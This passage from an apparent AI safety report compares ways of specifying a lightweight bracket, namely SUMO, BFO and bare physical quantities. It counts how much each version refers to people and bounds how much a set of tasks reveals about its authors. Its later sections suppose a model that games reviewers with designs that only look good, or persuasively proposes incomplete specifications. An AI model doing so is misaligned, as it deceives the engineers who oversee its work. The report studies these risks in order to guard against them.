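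Suppose an engineer wants a bracket that weighs less than 150 grams and can carry 200 newtons, about the weight of 20 kilograms. The engineer could state this task in SUMO's terms, in BFO's, or in physical quantities alone. In the simplified versions below, b stands for the bracket.

| SUMO | BFO | Bare physical quantities |
|---|---|---|
| b is a Device | b is an object | b is a solid body, fixed over one face |
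| b hasPurpose: b supports a force of 200 newtons | b has a function, which it realizes when it supports a force of 200 newtons | a force of 200 newtons acts on b, parallel to that face and 100 millimetres from it |
| | | the stress in b stays below its yield stress |
| the mass of b is less than 150 grams | the mass of b is less than 150 grams | the mass of b is less than 150 grams |

The yield stress is the stress at which a material starts to bend permanently.

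In SUMO, the English documentation for "Device" implies an agent who intended to make the thing. The term "hasPurpose" seems more suitable for a restricted system, but it also implies an agent. Its entry describes a purpose of this kind as a "conventional goal", from which the designers have "neutralized" the agent's intention, yet SUMO's axioms give every purpose an agent. A prover can therefore infer that an agent exists without knowing who it is or predicting anything it does.

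The SUMO version also has a weakness as a specification. SUMO distinguishes a thing's purpose from its result, so a thing can have a purpose it fails to achieve. A cardboard bracket that collapses under 200 newtons can still have the purpose of carrying that load, so it satisfies the statement. The engineer would have to add that the bracket actually supports the load.

The BFO version excludes the cardboard bracket because it lacks the necessary disposition. Like the stone used as a hammer, an offcut of exactly the same shape and metal as the designed bracket is also excluded, because nobody designed it to carry the load. If the program that designs the bracket has no intentions, the intention presumably has to come from the engineer.

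The bare version requires only calculation. For a straight rectangular bar of length L, width w and height h, with a force F at the free end, the greatest bending stress is at the fixed end:

σ = 6FL / (wh²)

1. Take a bar 100 millimetres long, 20 millimetres wide and 10 millimetres high.
2. With F = 200 newtons, the greatest bending stress is 60 million newtons per square metre.
3. A common aluminium alloy yields at about 270 million, so the bar stays straight.
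4. The bar's volume is 20 cubic centimetres. At 2.7 grams per cubic centimetre, its mass is 54 grams, well below the limit.
5. The same bar in steel would also stay straight, but its mass would be about 157 grams, so it fails.

No step involves an estimate of what anybody thinks or wants.

### Counting the people

The next table tags each term by selection, mention and prediction. The tags are this report's own analysis, and SUMO's or BFO's developers might dispute some of them. The table leaves out words of logic and pure geometry, such as "less than" and "parallel".

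| Terms | Used in | Selection | Mention | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mass, gram, force, newton | all three | yes | no | no |
| supports | SUMO, BFO | yes | no | no |
| Device, hasPurpose | SUMO | yes | yes | no |
| object, realizes | BFO | yes | no | no |
| function | BFO | yes | yes | no |
| solid body, fixed, millimetre, stress, yield stress | bare | yes | no | no |

Selection therefore applies to all seven terms in the SUMO version, all eight in the BFO version and all nine in the bare version. Mention applies to two terms in the SUMO version, one in the BFO version and none in the bare version. Prediction applies to no terms in any version.

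The "yes" tag for "object" means only that somebody wanted the category in the vocabulary. BFO's developers would probably still dispute the tag, because they regard objects as a category of reality. People's choices also shape physics terms such as "yield stress". Many metals have no sharp point at which permanent bending starts, so engineers often use the stress that leaves a permanent stretch of 0.2%. They chose 0.2% for convenience, and a program can apply it without any information about why they chose it.

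The zeros for prediction hold only for this task, in which the engineer states the purpose or function. If the task were to search a scrapyard for devices, a program following SUMO's English documentation would have to work out what somebody wanted each object for. Requiring the bracket to be "safe in a child's bedroom" would also change the zeros to ones, unless the engineer replaced that requirement with numbers.

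The counts show that choosing barer terms removed mentions of people from this task but didn't affect prediction, which was absent from the start. They depend on how finely one divides the terms, and they don't measure how much a program could learn about people.

### What the bare version leaves out

The aluminium bar satisfies every line of the bare version, but it has no screw holes. The specification assumes that one face is fixed but does not require any means of fixing it. The engineer would have to add the holes, which would weaken the bar, and then repeat the calculation.

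The bare version also can't express the bracket's purpose. If the bar bends after ten years, a program can report that the stress exceeded a limit, but not that the bracket is broken, since a thing can be broken only if it was supposed to do something. The program also can't suggest an alternative, because the bare version has already fixed a face and a distance. The engineer may only want a shelf to stay up and be just as happy with a cord from the ceiling. The SUMO version states the purpose separately from the shape, so a program could use it to look for other ways to support the load.

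It also leaves out everyone who will handle the bracket. The bar could have edges sharp enough to cut a hand. A rule that every edge must be rounded to a radius of at least 1 millimetre would prevent this without mentioning hands, but somebody has to think of it. The less the language can describe, the more of these rules the engineer has to work out before the machine starts.

### What a set of tasks gives away

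Even a system that receives only bare tasks could learn about the people who set them. Kumar and Garrabrant raise this objection themselves, noting that abstract puzzles carry information about their designers, especially if they were adapted from human problems. A thousand bracket tasks might show that loads of 100 and 200 newtons are far more common than loads of 187, which suggests that the tasks were written by people who count in tens. The loads might also cluster around what one person can lift. A sudden run of tasks about ventilator parts could reveal an epidemic.

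Information theory sets an upper limit on this leak. Suppose that each task consists only of a whole number of newtons and a whole number of grams, each from 1 to 1,000. There are a million possible tasks, so:

I(task; author) ≤ H(task) ≤ log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits

I is the average amount of information a task gives about its author, and H is the average amount it contains in total. I cannot exceed H, so at about 20 bits per task, a thousand tasks can reveal at most about 20,000 bits about their authors through these numbers. That is about 2,500 bytes, or a page of plain text. The true figure would be lower, because much of the variation has nothing to do with the authors. But tasks that include detailed shapes contain far more than 20 bits each, and the choice of terms also reveals something.

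An AI would learn far less about people from a page of text about brackets than it would need to manipulate anyone. Rewarding the system during training for guessing which task comes next would be more worrying, since that would give it a reason to work out who was asking and why. Designers could avoid such rewards and mix the real tasks with randomly generated ones. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly argue that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Some information about people would remain, since people still have to choose what the generator produces.

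### Systems that have already read about people

A more serious objection is that a system trained on human text contains models of people, whatever language its tasks are written in. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues explain that a language model learns to continue text by many different kinds of people, and so learns to imitate people with goals. Given the bare bracket task, it may well infer that someone is putting up a shelf.

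This objection seems decisive against using a task language as the only safeguard, because the language can exclude people from the task but can't stop the system from modelling them. To build an AI that is restricted in the strict sense, developers would also have to control the training data, as Hubinger proposed. They could use a conventional program that searches through shapes, or train a model entirely on simulated physics. ARIA's change of plan suggests that formal tasks will more often be given to general models.

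A bare task language can still be useful with such a model, for a different reason. Kumar and Garrabrant worried that an AI with human models would produce designs that merely look good to reviewers. If the task is stated in physical quantities, a separate program can calculate the design's stress and mass, and how good the design looks won't affect the result. Dalrymple makes a similar point in ARIA's interview, saying that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

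The specification protects the engineer only on the points it covers. If it omits screw holes, a persuasive model could still offer a bar without them and explain why none are needed. If the same model helps write the specification, it could propose one that looks complete but leaves out the edges. The engineer would then have to judge by appearances again, so someone other than the model needs to check the specification against what people want.

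Kumar and Garrabrant describe how tasks can leak information about people to a system, but they do not measure how much. One way to measure this would be to train two identical systems without human text, one on engineers' real tasks and the other on random tasks in the same vocabulary. Researchers could then test how well they can recover facts about people, such as how high an adult can reach, from each system's internal states. A difference between the two would show what the choice of tasks had revealed. To measure what the vocabulary itself reveals, researchers would need a third system with a different vocabulary. In either case, they would detect only the facts about people that they had thought to test for.
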